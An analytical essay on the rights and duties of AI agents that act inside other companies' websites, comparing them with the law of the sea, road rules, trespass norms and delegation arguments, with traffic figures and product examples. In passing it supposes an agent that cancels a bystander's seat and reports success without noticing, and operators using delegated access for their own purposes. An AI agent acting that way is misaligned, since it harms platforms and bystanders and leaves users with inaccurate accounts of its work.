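# Rights and duties of AI agents acting inside other parties' systems

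## What it means for an AI agent to act inside someone else's system

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task in several steps, such as opening web pages, filling in forms or calling other companies' programming interfaces. Many of those steps take place on computers owned by neither the person who set the task nor the company that supplies the agent. For example, an agent might work inside a shop's website to order shoes, or inside a mail service to answer a message. The owners of these systems mostly built them for people, and many have never agreed to let agents use them.

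For a long time this hardly mattered, because agents failed too often at such tasks. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, write that this changed in late 2025 and argue that agents are now limited mainly by whether other companies give them access. Agents have since become a consumer product, and Meta launched one called Muse in September 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it runs on a dedicated virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) with its own browser.

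### The parties

Suppose a user with an account on a rail-ticket site tells an agent to move a booking from a morning train to an afternoon one. The user is the person or organisation that gives the agent its task. The agent operator is the company that supplies or runs the agent, such as Meta for Muse or OpenAI for ChatGPT. The platform is both the system the agent enters, here the rail-ticket site, and the company that owns it.

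Two other parties are easy to overlook. The first is the network company, such as Cloudflare, that many platforms put in front of their servers. Every request passes through its machines first, and it can block a request before it reaches the platform. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, puts the share of the web behind Cloudflare's network at more than 20%, so Cloudflare's default settings have a large effect on which automated visitors get in across the web. The second is the bystander. If the booking also covers a colleague, the same page shows the name, seat and perhaps phone number of that colleague, who gave no instruction to anybody.

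### Three ways to rebook a seat

What the rail company sees, and what the operator learns, depends on where the agent runs.

Some agents work in the user's own browser, such as the assistant built into Perplexity's Comet browser and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. If the user has already logged in to the rail site, the browser holds a session cookie, a unique string of characters that the site's server sent at login. The browser returns the cookie with every later request, so the site recognises the user without asking for the password again. Anyone who holds a valid session cookie can usually act as that user until the session ends.

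The rebooking then runs as a loop. The browser requests the booking page and the rail site returns it. The assistant takes a screenshot of the page or extracts its text, then sends it with the user's instruction to the operator's servers, where the model runs. The servers send back the next step, such as clicking "change seat". The browser performs the click, which sends a new request to the rail site, and the loop repeats.

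According to EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), only the user's computer contacts the platform when someone uses Perplexity's Comet, and the user's password stays on that device. EFF, a digital-rights group, and its allies filed the brief in support of Perplexity, which Amazon had sued. The appeals court in that case described the same exchange of screenshots and instructions as the brief, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

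EFF and its allies say Perplexity receives limited information about the page, along with any browsing history relevant to the task. That may be a fair description for a page listing shoes, but a screenshot of a booking page contains everything visible on it, including the colleague's details. The rail company sees the user's cookie and usual internet address, and little in the request itself shows that a model chose the clicks.

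Other agents work in a browser on the operator's servers, and the user's computer only needs to send the instruction. The remote browser contacts the rail site from a data centre and starts without the user's cookies, so somebody has to log in again. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* tells users to enter credentials through a secure sign-in form and never in the conversation. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* adds that the credentials go straight to the cloud browser, where the model cannot see them, and that the work continues after the user switches the computer off. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes a different arrangement, in which the user takes control of the remote browser to log in and the system captures no screenshots while they do.

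These precautions protect the password but do much less for the rest of the session. After login, the operator's machine holds the session cookie and receives the full content of every page the agent opens. When an agent runs in the user's browser instead, the operator receives only what the assistant sends it. Requests also reach the platform from a different kind of address. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an analysis by DataDome, which sells bot protection, in which 99.3% of a sample of Muse's requests came from cloud and content-delivery infrastructure. A rail site that blocks data-centre addresses would turn Muse away but let Comet through, even if both were doing the same task for the same kind of customer.

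Some platforms also offer a programming interface, a set of commands that other software can send directly, so an agent does not need to use their web pages. To use the interface on a user's behalf, the agent needs an access token, a string of characters that the platform issues once the user approves the connection. Unlike a password, a token can have limited permissions and an expiry date, and the platform can cancel it without affecting the user's account.

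In the example, the user presses "connect" in the agent's application, logs in on the rail company's page and approves a list of permissions. The rail company then issues the token to the operator. The operator's server sends the token with a command to change the booking, and the platform returns the new seat number. The user's computer sends the instruction and the approval, and the password goes only to the rail company. The booking data travels from the platform to the operator without passing through the user's computer.

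An agent's permissions can be narrow. Tom's Guide's *Meta just launched an AI that can actually run your life online* notes that a user can give Muse access to an email account without letting it send messages. A cookie rarely allows such limits, since it gives access to everything the logged-in user could open. When a connected application supports the task, OpenAI advises users to choose it over the cloud browser.

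This route exists only where the platform's owner has decided to admit some kind of outside software and has built an interface for it. Common standards are making such interfaces easier to build. Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026), in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, point to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. Its authorisation framework builds on OAuth, a widely used method for issuing tokens. DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report Q2 2026* (2026) described traffic over this protocol as measurable by that quarter.

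One product may use several of these routes. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* lists both a hosted virtual computer and connectors that use the Model Context Protocol. A user who asks about a train may not know which route the agent took.

### Logged in or logged out, reading or acting

Anyone can look up the afternoon trains and their fares without an account, but the agent needs the user's login to open the booking. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas* describes an optional logged-out mode in Atlas, a browser that OpenAI closed in August 2026. In this mode, the agent used no existing cookies and entered no account without the user's specific approval. This was meant to limit the damage if an attacker got past the agent's safeguards.

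Whether an agent reads or acts is separate from whether it needs a login. It can read the booking page, which requires a login, or act without one by sending a complaint through a public contact form. Rebooking requires a login and also changes things, because it frees one seat, takes another and may cost the user a nonrefundable fare difference. Operators treat such steps with more caution. OpenAI wrote in the July 2026 version of *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* that it had designed ChatGPT to ask for confirmation before an action that creates a financial or legal commitment or that may be hard to undo.

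So far, agents mostly read. HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) reports that 80% of the agent visits the company detected in August 2026 were to product and search pages, 7.1% to account pages, 5.5% to login pages and 2.1% to checkout and payment pages. Travel sites received 16.3% of the visits, so the rail example is ordinary. The figures come from HUMAN's own customers, and a visit to a checkout page may not end in a purchase.

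But the more sensitive uses are growing. AI requests to login pages rose eightfold in six months, according to *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026). In the sample of Muse's traffic, 8.9% of requests went to logins, payments, shopping carts, forms and similar pages, mostly forms.

### Agents and crawlers

A crawler is an automated program that fetches many pages for its operator's own purposes, such as building a search index or collecting text to train an AI model. A user-authorised agent acts on one user's instruction and within that user's permissions. For example, an agent that rebooks a passenger's seat opens a handful of pages that the passenger could have opened by hand, while a crawler on the same site might fetch every timetable the company publishes without a request from any passenger.

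Cloudflare found in July 2025 that user-directed visits rose and fell with the time of day, as human activity does, while training crawls followed no clear cycle. Muse's requests also showed a pattern consistent with user activity, according to DataDome.

The line between agents and crawlers is less clear than the definitions suggest. Pattison and colleagues describe an agent that collects reviews from many pages while looking for a restaurant, which for a few minutes looks much like crawling. The same companies also run both. Pogorelec notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon each use separately named bots for training, search and pages that a user has asked about.

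Site owners have two older ways to tell automated visitors what they may do. The first is robots.txt, a file that lists which visitors may fetch which pages. Compliance is voluntary, and the file does not block access by itself.

Operators disagree about whether robots.txt, the file that tells bots which pages they may visit, applies to AI agents. Search Engine Journal's *Google-Agent* (2026) reports that Google's user-triggered visitors generally ignore the file. Google's reasoning is that a person requested the page, just as when someone types an address into Chrome, which also ignores the file. The equivalent bots from OpenAI and Anthropic, ChatGPT-User and Claude-User, follow it. An agent in the user's own browser gives no bot name, so a site owner cannot list it by name in the file.

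The other instrument is the terms of service, the contract a platform sets for its users, who typically accept it when they open an account. Pattison and colleagues list typical clauses against bots, automated access and sharing login credentials, and name Amazon, LinkedIn and eBay among the companies with such terms. If the rail company has a clause like these, the user may have agreed years ago not to do what the agent is about to do.

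### How much of the traffic is which

The companies that publish traffic figures tend to sell tools for managing bots, and they use the word "agent" loosely. Weiss and colleagues write that agent traffic passed half of all internet traffic in 2026, but their figure covers every non-human visitor, including ordinary search engines. DataDome counted nearly 25 billion "AI agent" requests in the third quarter of 2026, and two Meta crawlers made half of them.

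Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index*, a running count across more than 5,000 websites, comes closest to measuring bots' share of all web traffic. In August 2026, bots made 35% of visits. Collectors of training data accounted for 10.9% of the bot traffic, or about 4% of all visits, and assistants that fetch a page to answer a user's question accounted for 3.8%, or a little over 1% of all visits. The index covers sites that use the company's analytics, so these figures are a rough guide at best.

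Other counts differ a good deal. *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) reports that the data company 51Degrees attributed 13% of web sessions to AI bots in the year to May 2026, up from 8% a year before. PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic* gives Cloudflare's figure for 2025 as 4.2% of page requests. Both counts exclude Google's main crawler, which serves both ordinary search and AI.

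Training accounts for the largest share of AI traffic. TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) took the following shares of AI crawler requests from Cloudflare's public data on 1 October 2026. The date matters because Cloudflare had relabelled the series twice since July.

| Declared purpose | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 40.8% | 47.6% |
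| Several purposes at once | 55.6% | 38.9% |
| Search | 1.3% | 8.3% |
| A user's request | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| Undeclared | 0.5% | 1.6% |

This table understates agent traffic because it covers only bots that Cloudflare has verified. An agent in a user's browser looks like the user, so the table leaves it out. The omission is large, since two such agents, Comet and the Claude extension, made up nearly 63% of the agent traffic that HUMAN detected in August 2026. DataDome, which also tries to detect agents that drive a browser, counted 12.5 million requests from them in August and 58.2 million in September. Even the September count was less than 1% of the AI requests on its network in an average month that quarter. Agent traffic is also shifting towards agents that run on the operators' servers. ChatGPT's cloud browser led DataDome's September count and Muse made up a third of it, while Comet's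 traffic had fallen by 65% since July.

### What the rail company might ask

Komaitis and Chowdhury argue that it is no longer enough to check whether a user or a device is genuine, and that one also has to know which agent is acting, for whom, and what that person authorised it to do. In the rail company's case, it is unclear whether the agent needs the company's permission as well as the user's, and whether it must identify itself even when it works in the user's own browser and would otherwise go unnoticed. The operator also now holds a screenshot showing the colleague's name and seat, and somebody has to decide how much of that it may keep. If the company objects, it is far from obvious whether it may block the agent, close a paying passenger's account or go to court.

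## Rights of passage and road rules as models for agents

In the dispute between the rail company and its passenger's agent, one party wants to cross a place or do business in it, and another controls the place. Such disputes are old, and the law of the sea and road traffic law both have detailed rules for them, which makes both attractive models for agents. Neither covers AI agents on websites, so a borrowed rule would bind nobody until a legislature or court adopted it or parties wrote it into a contract.

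### Innocent passage

The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea governs what ships may do in other countries' waters. Krishnamurthy notes in *Anchoring Digital Sovereignty* (2025) that 164 of the 193 UN member states have ratified it. The United States has not, though it accepts the rules on passage as customary international law.

Part II of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, *Territorial Sea and Contiguous Zone*, gives a coastal state sovereignty over a belt of sea up to 12 nautical miles wide. But under article 17, ships of every state have a right of innocent passage through that belt without asking first.

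Article 18 defines passage as crossing the territorial sea or sailing through it to or from a port. The ship must keep going without delay. It may stop or anchor only as part of ordinary navigation, in an emergency or to rescue others.

Article 19 makes passage innocent as long as it does not harm the "peace, good order or security" of the coastal state, and lists twelve activities that count as harmful. These include threats of force, but also fishing and survey work, even when they do no damage. Spying counts only if it aims to prejudice the state's defence or security, whereas survey work counts whatever its purpose. The last item covers any activity with no direct bearing on passage. A similar rule for websites would let an agent read the booking page it came for, but forbid it to copy the whole timetable for its operator on the way, even if the copying cost the rail company nothing.

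Article 20 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires submarines to travel on the surface and show their flag in the territorial sea. The closest counterpart to a submarine is an agent running in the user's own browser, because the platform can hardly tell it apart from the user.

The coastal state keeps considerable power. Article 21 lets it make laws for passing ships on listed subjects, such as traffic safety, fishing, pollution and customs. It must publish these laws, and ships must obey them. But it may not regulate the design, crew or equipment of foreign ships unless it is applying generally accepted international standards. A ship that crosses the waters of six countries could not practically be rebuilt for each one, and it would be similarly impractical to modify an agent for each of the sixty shops it visits in an afternoon. Article 22 also lets the state confine ships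 to marked sea lanes where safety requires it, taking traffic density into account. A rail company does something similar when it sends agents to its programming interface instead of its web pages.

Under Article 24, the coastal state must not hamper innocent passage, including by imposing requirements that have the "practical effect" of denying it. Platforms would like this duty least. It would prohibit a site from admitting agents in its published rules while setting them an unsolvable puzzle on every page. The state also may not discriminate between ships by nationality, or by the country their cargo comes from or goes to, and it must publicise any danger to navigation that it knows about.

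If passage is not innocent, article 25 allows the state to take the necessary steps to prevent it. The state may also suspend innocent passage for everyone, but only temporarily, in specified areas, when this is essential to its security, and after public notice. Article 26 forbids charges for passage itself, but the state may charge a ship for specific services, at the same rate for all ships.

Some straits are so important to world shipping that these limits on the coastal state are not enough. In a strait that links two stretches of open sea, the United Nations' *Straits Used for International Navigation* gives ships and aircraft a stronger right, transit passage, which the bordering states may not impede or suspend. The right covers only continuous and expeditious transit, and Article 40 bans research and survey work along the way unless the bordering states authorise it beforehand.

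### Flags

Part VII of the treaty, which the Philippine site IMOA reproduces, makes the state whose flag a ship flies responsible for that ship. Article 91 lets each state decide which ships it will register, but requires a "genuine link" between the state and the ship. Under article 92, a ship sails under one flag and may not change it during a voyage. Other states may treat a ship that switches between two flags at its convenience as having none.

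Article 94 requires the flag state to keep a register of its ships and exercise effective control over them. The state must ensure that surveyors inspect each ship and that the master and officers are qualified. A foreign state with clear grounds to think this control has failed may report the facts to the flag state, which must then investigate.

The agent operator is the natural counterpart of the flag state. A rail company that caught an agent misbehaving would report it to its operator, such as Meta or OpenAI, which would have to investigate the complaint and act on it. This arrangement is weak because the operator earns money from the agent it is supposed to police.

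Part VII also protects ships from overzealous policing. A warship may board a foreign merchant ship on the high seas if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship has no nationality. If the suspicion turns out to be wrong and the ship did nothing to justify it, article 110 entitles the ship to compensation for its losses. Under a similar rule, a platform that blocked a well-behaved agent by mistake would owe compensation for the resulting losses.

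### Plates, licences and insurance

Road law divides responsibility more finely. The number plate identifies the vehicle, the licence permits the driver to drive, and the insurance pays for harm to other people caused by the vehicle's use. Most countries have some version of all three. The details here are from Great Britain, mainly its Road Traffic Act 1988.

The police can look up a number plate in a register to find the vehicle's keeper, who must then help them identify the driver. Passers-by can report the vehicle by its plate without learning who owns it. A similar system for agents would be an attractive compromise, because a platform could trace a misbehaving agent without every site learning which user had sent it.

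A driving licence shows that a person has passed a test for a class of vehicle, and a court can take it away. An equivalent for agents would require them to pass a competence test before they may, for example, make payments. Unlike a driver, an agent can have its underlying model replaced overnight by its operator, and the old test result may then be weak evidence of the new model's competence.

Insurance is compulsory because drivers often cause more damage than they can pay for. The Act forbids using a motor vehicle on a public road without cover for injury and damage to others.

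After an accident that injures someone else or damages their property, the driver must stop and give their name and address, the owner's details and the registration number to anyone who asks with reasonable grounds. A driver who does not give these details must report the accident to the police within 24 hours. Article 98 of the convention sets a similar rule at sea. After a collision, the master must help the other ship and, where possible, give the name of their own ship, its port of registry and its next port of call.

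Suppose the rebooking agent cancels the colleague's seat by mistake. A duty to stop would require it to make no further changes and to tell the rail company what it had done and which operator runs it. The agent can only do this if it notices the mistake. Drivers usually notice a collision, but an agent may finish the task and report success without realizing that anything went wrong.

The table below pairs each rule with its nearest counterpart on a website. The right-hand column is extrapolation, not current law.

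| Older rule | Counterpart for an agent or a platform |
|---|---|
| Passage is continuous and expeditious (article 18) | The agent opens the pages its task needs, then leaves |
| No fishing or survey work (19) | The agent does not harvest data beyond its task |
| Submarines surface and show their flag (20) | An agent that looks like a human visitor declares itself |
| The state publishes its laws and leaves ship design alone (21) | The platform publishes rules on conduct and does not dictate which AI model an agent uses |
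| No hampering or discrimination (24) | The platform sets no impossible hurdles and does not favour its own agent |
| Necessary steps against harmful passage; temporary suspension (25) | The platform stops the offending agent, and shuts out all agents only briefly and after notice |
| Charges only for services (26) | No entry fee for agents as such, but a fee for extras such as a faster interface |
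| Unimpeded transit through straits, without surveys (38–40) | Companies that merely carry requests let them through, and agents do not map the systems they cross |
| Flag-state duties (91–94) | The operator keeps a record of its agents, supervises them and investigates complaints |
| Number plate | An identifier that leads to a responsible party without naming the user to everyone |
| Driving licence | A competence test before an agent takes risky actions |
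| Compulsory insurance | The operator carries cover for harm to platforms and bystanders |
| Duty to stop after a collision | The agent halts, reports the damage and names its operator |

### Calling at a port

According to HUMAN Security's figures, agents mostly visit product and search pages. An agent that opens a product page has usually reached its destination, so most agents are not passing through a site on the way to another.

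Under the convention, a voyage to a port counts as passage, but article 25 lets the coastal state prevent any breach of the conditions on which it admits ships to the port. Krishnamurthy explains that the waters inside the coastal baseline, including harbours, come under the same full sovereignty as dry land. A ship therefore has a right to approach a port but no general right to dock. If the rail site is treated as a port, the company decides who may log in and on what terms. Innocent passage thus supports much weaker rights for agents than the phrase seems to suggest.

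The convention's rules for land-locked countries look more useful here. Article 125 gives these countries a right to reach the sea across their neighbours' territory. The countries must agree the terms, and the neighbour may protect its legitimate interests. Article 127 bars charges on this traffic, except payment for services. An access token is similar because the platform and the operator agree in advance what the agent may do. However, a platform can decline to offer an interface, whereas a land-locked country has a right of access before any terms are agreed.

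True passage does occur on the web at the level of infrastructure, when a request crosses Cloudflare's machines on its way to someone else's server. Rules like those for straits would stop Cloudflare from blocking agents on its own initiative. The comparison fits in that the agent has no other route, since the treaty generally withholds transit passage where ships have an equally convenient route through open sea. But the site's owner chose Cloudflare, often precisely so that it would turn some visitors away, and a port does not hire a strait to screen ships in this way.

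### States and private owners

The convention is a bargain among states. *The Law of the Sea and the International Regulation of Shipping*, a 2026 paper from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, cites provisions on a state's powers and duties towards private ships, both its own and foreign ones. Most parties to the convention have both a coast and ships, so each gives up some control at home in return for free movement abroad. A few companies on the web are in a similar position, such as Amazon, which has a shop to protect and also sends out bots. But a small retailer with no bots of its own would gain nothing by letting in everyone else's.

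Krishnamurthy argues that the right of innocent passage limited states' control over their own waters from the start, though some international lawyers regard it as an exception that states made later. In the seventeenth century, Hugo Grotius held that nobody could own the sea and John Selden held that states could own parts of it, yet both accepted innocent passage. States later claimed only the strip of sea that a cannon on the shore could reach.

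A company controls its website from the start, because it pays for the servers, writes the pages and decides whether to put them online. The presumption of free movement at sea therefore does not automatically apply to websites, and anyone who wants it for agents has to justify it on other grounds.

Krishnamurthy wants to apply the law of the sea to the internet, but the proposal concerns the powers of states, not AI agents. Many governments claim full territorial sovereignty over the internet equipment on their soil. The African Union holds that any unauthorised access by one state to another's equipment is unlawful, however harmless. Yet 21 of the 30 national governments with published statements on international law online endorse a free, open and global internet. Krishnamurthy doubts that these commitments are compatible, because international law does little to stop a state from shutting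 foreigners out of its networks.

Krishnamurthy proposes, as a direction for future law, that states have limited rights that weaken with distance, as they do at sea. A state would have complete control over some systems, such as defence networks or power grids. Foreigners would have a right to reach ordinary sites and services inside the country, as long as they did not harm its peace, good order or security. Traffic that crossed the country between two points abroad would have the most freedom. Even if states adopted this proposal, it would restrain only governments that blocked foreign traffic, and the rail company could still block Muse.

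In *Is the Captain a Code?*, Bouyayachen argues that a flag state's duty of control should extend to the algorithms that increasingly help to steer ships, and that a state should not escape responsibility because it cannot see how they work. The argument is about ships, but the same reasoning could apply to an operator that cannot explain what its AI agent did. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a legal register that would link each AI agent to an identified person or company, much as article 91 links a ship to a flag.

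### Few ships, many agents

A large ship is expensive, slow to build and hard to hide, and much of the law of the sea depends on these facts. A flag state can keep a register because new ships arrive at a manageable rate, and losing a registration is a serious penalty because the owner cannot quickly replace the ship. But an operator can start a thousand copies of an agent in minutes, so banning one copy has little effect unless the ban also covers the operator or the user.

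Scale also changes what counts as harmless. One agent that checks a fare every few seconds is a nuisance at most, but a hundred thousand of them could take the rail site down, even if each one follows the rules. The convention's rules mostly apply to ships one at a time. The closest it comes to a rule on scale is its provision on sea lanes, which takes heavy traffic into account.

Ships also sometimes hide who they are. Bouyayachen describes vessels in the Baltic and the Persian Gulf that conceal illicit cargo transfers by broadcasting false positions over the system ships use to identify themselves. The tanker Pablo, which exploded off Malaysia in 2023, had a history of such deception and no known insurer, so coastal authorities could not tell who would pay for the clean-up.

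Flags are also open to abuse, since many countries register ships that foreigners own. The concern that these countries are too remote to control such ships has largely subsided, according to *From Flags of Convenience to Flags of Deceit* (2025). That is mildly encouraging for agents, because an operator is also far away from the sites its agents visit. False signals are more worrying, because if a tanker can signal a false location, a few lines of text in a web request that claim to come from a reputable operator prove very little.

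### Road, right of way or shop

The rules for entering land provide other models, and Orin Kerr, an American law professor, wrote the best-known account of how they apply to computers. In *Norms of Computer Trespass*, Kerr (2016) starts from the fact that trespass statutes barely define trespass. New York's statute, for example, forbids people to enter premises without "licence or privilege" but does not explain when they have either. People know the rules anyway from shared norms about the kind of place, the means of entry and who has permission to use it. A stranger may not enter a private home uninvited, but may walk into a flower shop on a weekday afternoon and look around. The stranger may not climb in through the shop's window or enter its staff room, and must leave if the owner says so.

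People have no such settled habits for computers. Kerr cites a survey of 593 American adults by Matthew Kugler, who asked about an employee checking the weather on a work computer against the employer's rules. Respondents rated how far this was authorised at an average of 2.32 on a scale from one to six, yet 60% thought it deserved no punishment. Public opinion on whether an agent is "authorised" to use a shop's website would probably be just as hard to apply. Kerr wants judges to choose sensible rules as a matter of policy and expects habits to follow.

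Kerr's proposed rule treats the web as a public square. A web server answers anyone who sends it a request, whether a person or a bot, so its owner has in effect invited everyone. The owner can close off part of the site by requiring authentication, usually a password, which checks that the visitor has a right to enter. Kerr treats lesser obstacles, such as terms of use and blocks on particular internet addresses, as speed bumps, and getting past them is not trespass. Kerr considers CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep bots out, a close case but concludes that they are also speed bumps, because the site shows every visitor the answer and because a bot's request is still the request of the person who runs the bot.

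On this view an agent that reads the public timetable does not trespass, even if the rail company's terms forbid bots. The booking page is behind a password, so Kerr's test there is whom the visitor is acting for. Kerr once gave an assistant the password to an email account so that she could collect students' assignments, and regards her access as authorised because she was acting for the account holder. Brian Rich bought a password from an employee of one of LendingTree's customers and used the financial site for his own benefit, which Kerr considers trespass. An agent that changes the passenger's seat resembles the assistant, but it would resemble Rich if its operator used the same login to collect fares for a rival service. Kerr had human helpers in mind, however, and whether software can take their place is a separate question.

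Not all judges treat a block on internet addresses as a mere speed bump. When Craigslist blocked the addresses of 3Taps, a company that was copying its advertisements, Judge Charles Breyer ruled that the block was a real barrier and that evading it was unauthorised access. Kerr replies that people's addresses often change in ordinary use. That is a good answer for someone who moves from a laptop to a phone, but a weaker one for an operator that switches data centres because a site has just blocked it.

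Sacharoff objects, more basically, that criminal trespass law was never a good model. It punishes innocent behaviour and invites arbitrary enforcement, and the computer version has inherited both faults. Sacharoff would probably abolish the trespass provision of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against unauthorised access. These faults are a reason for caution about jailing people for breaking website rules, but a much weaker reason to reject the shop as a guide to how a considerate visitor behaves.

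Kerr's public square also gives agents less than innocent passage would. Under Kerr's model, a visitor commits no crime by entering, but the owner may still put up obstacles or sue for breach of contract. If innocent passage applied, Article 24 of the convention would forbid many of those obstacles.

A public road is a better analogy for the network between the user and the site than for the site itself. Public authorities build roads for general use, whereas the rail company built its pages to sell tickets. Following road law also doesn't give anyone a right to enter private property. A driver with valid plates, licence and insurance still has no right to park in a stranger's yard.

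A right of way over private land is a closer model. It lets people cross along a fixed route for a limited purpose, and the landowner may not block it. The passenger has a similar claim to reach their own booking through the company's pages. But such a right usually has to be created by a grant, by statute or through long use, and agents are too new to have acquired one through long use. The European Union's 2015 payment services directive created a similar right for bank accounts. Authorised or registered firms may access a customer's account with the customer's consent, and they must carry insurance and identify themselves to the bank. The directive combines a right of access, like that on a footpath, with duties like those of road users, which suggests that the combination can work where a legislator is willing to impose it.

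The shop is the best model for most websites. On a transport company's website, the timetable is like the shop floor, the company's internal systems are like the staff room, and a passenger's account is like a locker to which the passenger holds the key. Shops generally serve a customer's assistant without fuss, which is manageable because an assistant's time costs money and a crowd at the door is easy to see. AI agents remove both safeguards, so the shop's customs need to be supplemented with road rules that at least require agents to carry a traceable identifier and to stop after doing damage.

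A shop's freedom to turn customers away is a poor model for a platform that has no competitors. Someone refused by one florist can go to another, but a passenger whose agent cannot use the rail site may have no other way to delegate the task. The law of the sea is useful here because it gives ships their strongest rights where they have no convenient alternative route. Similarly, a platform that customers cannot avoid should have to give better reasons for turning their agents away than one with a dozen competitors.

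## Whether a user's permission extends to the user's agent

In Kerr's view, a human assistant who has the account holder's password may act in the account holder's place. The case for letting software do the same might be weaker or stronger.

Pattison and colleagues argue that the user's permission does carry over. Their argument has four steps:

1. The user is entitled to a service, such as changing a seat on the rail company's site.
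2. A delegate exercises the user's entitlement and claims none of its own.
3. An AI agent that stays within the user's instructions, and within the limits that bind the user, is a means of using the service, like a browser.
4. So there is a strong presumption against blocking the agent.

The presumption is weaker than a right, because the rail company may still block the agent if it gives a good reason. The principle applies only to agents that can prove their authority.

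The second and third steps describe the agent differently, as a delegate that uses judgement on someone's behalf and as a browser that does what its user clicks. Wu's *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* finds the same two views in American law, where an agent is either an extension of the user or something like a friend the user sends to the shop. In August 2026, a US appeals court treated Perplexity's Comet as an extension of the user. The choice matters because a platform has more reason to refuse an agent that is like a friend than one that is like a browser.

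### Lending an account to a friend

A film-streaming service may forbid subscribers to lend their accounts to friends, and few people think this wrongs the subscriber. It is not obvious why the service should have to treat a subscriber's AI agent better than a friend. Pattison and colleagues reply that the service may lose a customer when a friend borrows an account, because the friend might otherwise have paid for the films. An AI agent gets nothing out of a film and would never have bought a subscription.

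That is true of the software, but the company that runs it does benefit, because it earns fees from its users and may receive every page the agent opens, including pages it would otherwise have to license. Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that trainers, hosts, developers and users all shape what an agent does, so it does not serve the user alone.

A better reply is to ask whose purpose the access serves. Kerr argues in *Norms of Computer Trespass* that account holders should have only a narrow power to pass on access, because an unlimited power would defeat the system owner's choice of whom to admit. A third party may therefore use the account only on the holder's behalf. Wu applies this test to AI agents. Courts would presume that the agent is acting on the user's behalf, and the platform could rebut this by showing that the agent's operator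 used a particular instance of access for its own purposes.

On this test, the streaming service may refuse a friend who wants to watch films, but it has much less reason to refuse a friend who logs in to cancel the subscription of a user in hospital. So a ban on lending accounts justifies refusing an operator that takes something for itself, but not banning agents in general.

Pattison and colleagues also compare the agent to a surrogate who makes medical decisions for a patient, which is too generous to most uses of agents. The patient cannot decide alone, but if the rail company blocks a passenger's agent, the passenger can still change the seat by hand and loses perhaps ten minutes. The comparison fits better if the passenger has a disability and cannot use the site unaided. Some entitlements cannot be delegated at all, such as a student's place in an exam.

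### Browsers, screen readers and ad blockers

Sites should not require people to use a particular browser, and Pattison and colleagues want the same neutrality for agents. In their view, using an agent changes only how the user accesses the site, even if the user is doing something else while the agent works.

However, browsers have a settled role that AI agents lack. As *What's Missing in the ‘Agentic’ Story* (2026) explains, a browser balances its user's interests against those of the sites it visits. Standards bodies negotiate that balance in the open, and users can choose among several browsers. A site's operator can therefore predict fairly well what a browser will do with a page. An agent, by contrast, might discard the page after one use, store it, or republish it.

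Browsers have sometimes broken this bargain too, for example when Google kept data from Chrome's private browsing mode. But browsers and agents still differ greatly, and the comparison better describes what agents could become under common standards than what they are now. Wu replies that American agency law already treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. This helps determine who is responsible for what a program does, but not what a site can expect from it.

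Pattison and colleagues add that the law has long protected ad blockers and screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people. Screen readers show that a site's owner cannot require everyone to take in a page as its designer intended. But a screen reader works at its listener's pace and leaves the choices to the listener.

Ad blockers are closer to what worries platforms, because they remove the ads that fund the page. But a legal right to run an ad blocker does not oblige any site to serve the person running it, and some news sites withhold articles until visitors turn it off. The comparison is therefore a good defence of users who send agents, but it only weakly supports the claim that platforms must admit them.

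### Speed, attention and numbers

The argument's first step is that the user is entitled to the service. That entitlement may not extend to the user's agent, because the rail company gave its permission to a person and may have assumed that a person would use the service.

The ordinary right to use an account settles whether a user may enter, but usually not whether the user must operate the account in person. Zhang and Xu (2026) call this the delegation gap in *Delegation Rights*. They propose to fill it with a right to delegate to an agent, subject to four limits. The user can revoke the delegation, the agent acts under the user's identity, the agent does only what the user may do, and the right concerns only how the user exercises existing permissions. It would not transfer the account to anyone, move data to another service or oblige the platform to build a programming interface.

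Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards an Agent-First Web* that sites could once assume a visitor was a single, accountable person browsing at human speed for personal use. Agents need not fit this description. Rinehart (2026) notes in *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web* that biology limits a human shopper's speed, while an operator can copy an agent and run the copies in parallel. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering a single query may generate 20 times the traffic of a human user.

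In March 2026 an agent called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia pages and writing new ones. Volunteer reviewers soon noticed, and the site banned it. Volunteers can manage one such agent, but open editing works partly because people write slowly, and hundreds of agents could write faster than volunteers can check.

These are good reasons to limit how fast agents work and how many come at once, but not to ban an agent that opens four pages at an ordinary pace to rebook a seat.

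Advertising is a harder problem, because an agent that opens even one page may never show its user the advertisements, and slowing the agent down would not help. Pattison and colleagues compare such agents to ad blockers, and add that the large platforms have themselves taken readers and revenue from publishers. The second point does not apply to small publishers. A person's freedom to ignore advertisements does not settle the matter either, since a television channel could not sell advertising time if all its viewers left the room during the commercials. A site that depends on advertising has a fair case for charging agents, but a weaker one for shutting them out.

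### When the owner writes the terms

If the rail company rewrote its terms so that only people could operate accounts, the user would no longer have the entitlement that the argument starts from, at least under the contract. eBay has done something similar by banning "buy-for-me agents", according to Rinehart. Defenders of the argument would then have to explain why owners should not be free to write such terms. Rinehart's strongest objection is that a right to use agents would have the government override private contracts and force companies to rebuild their systems before standards are settled.

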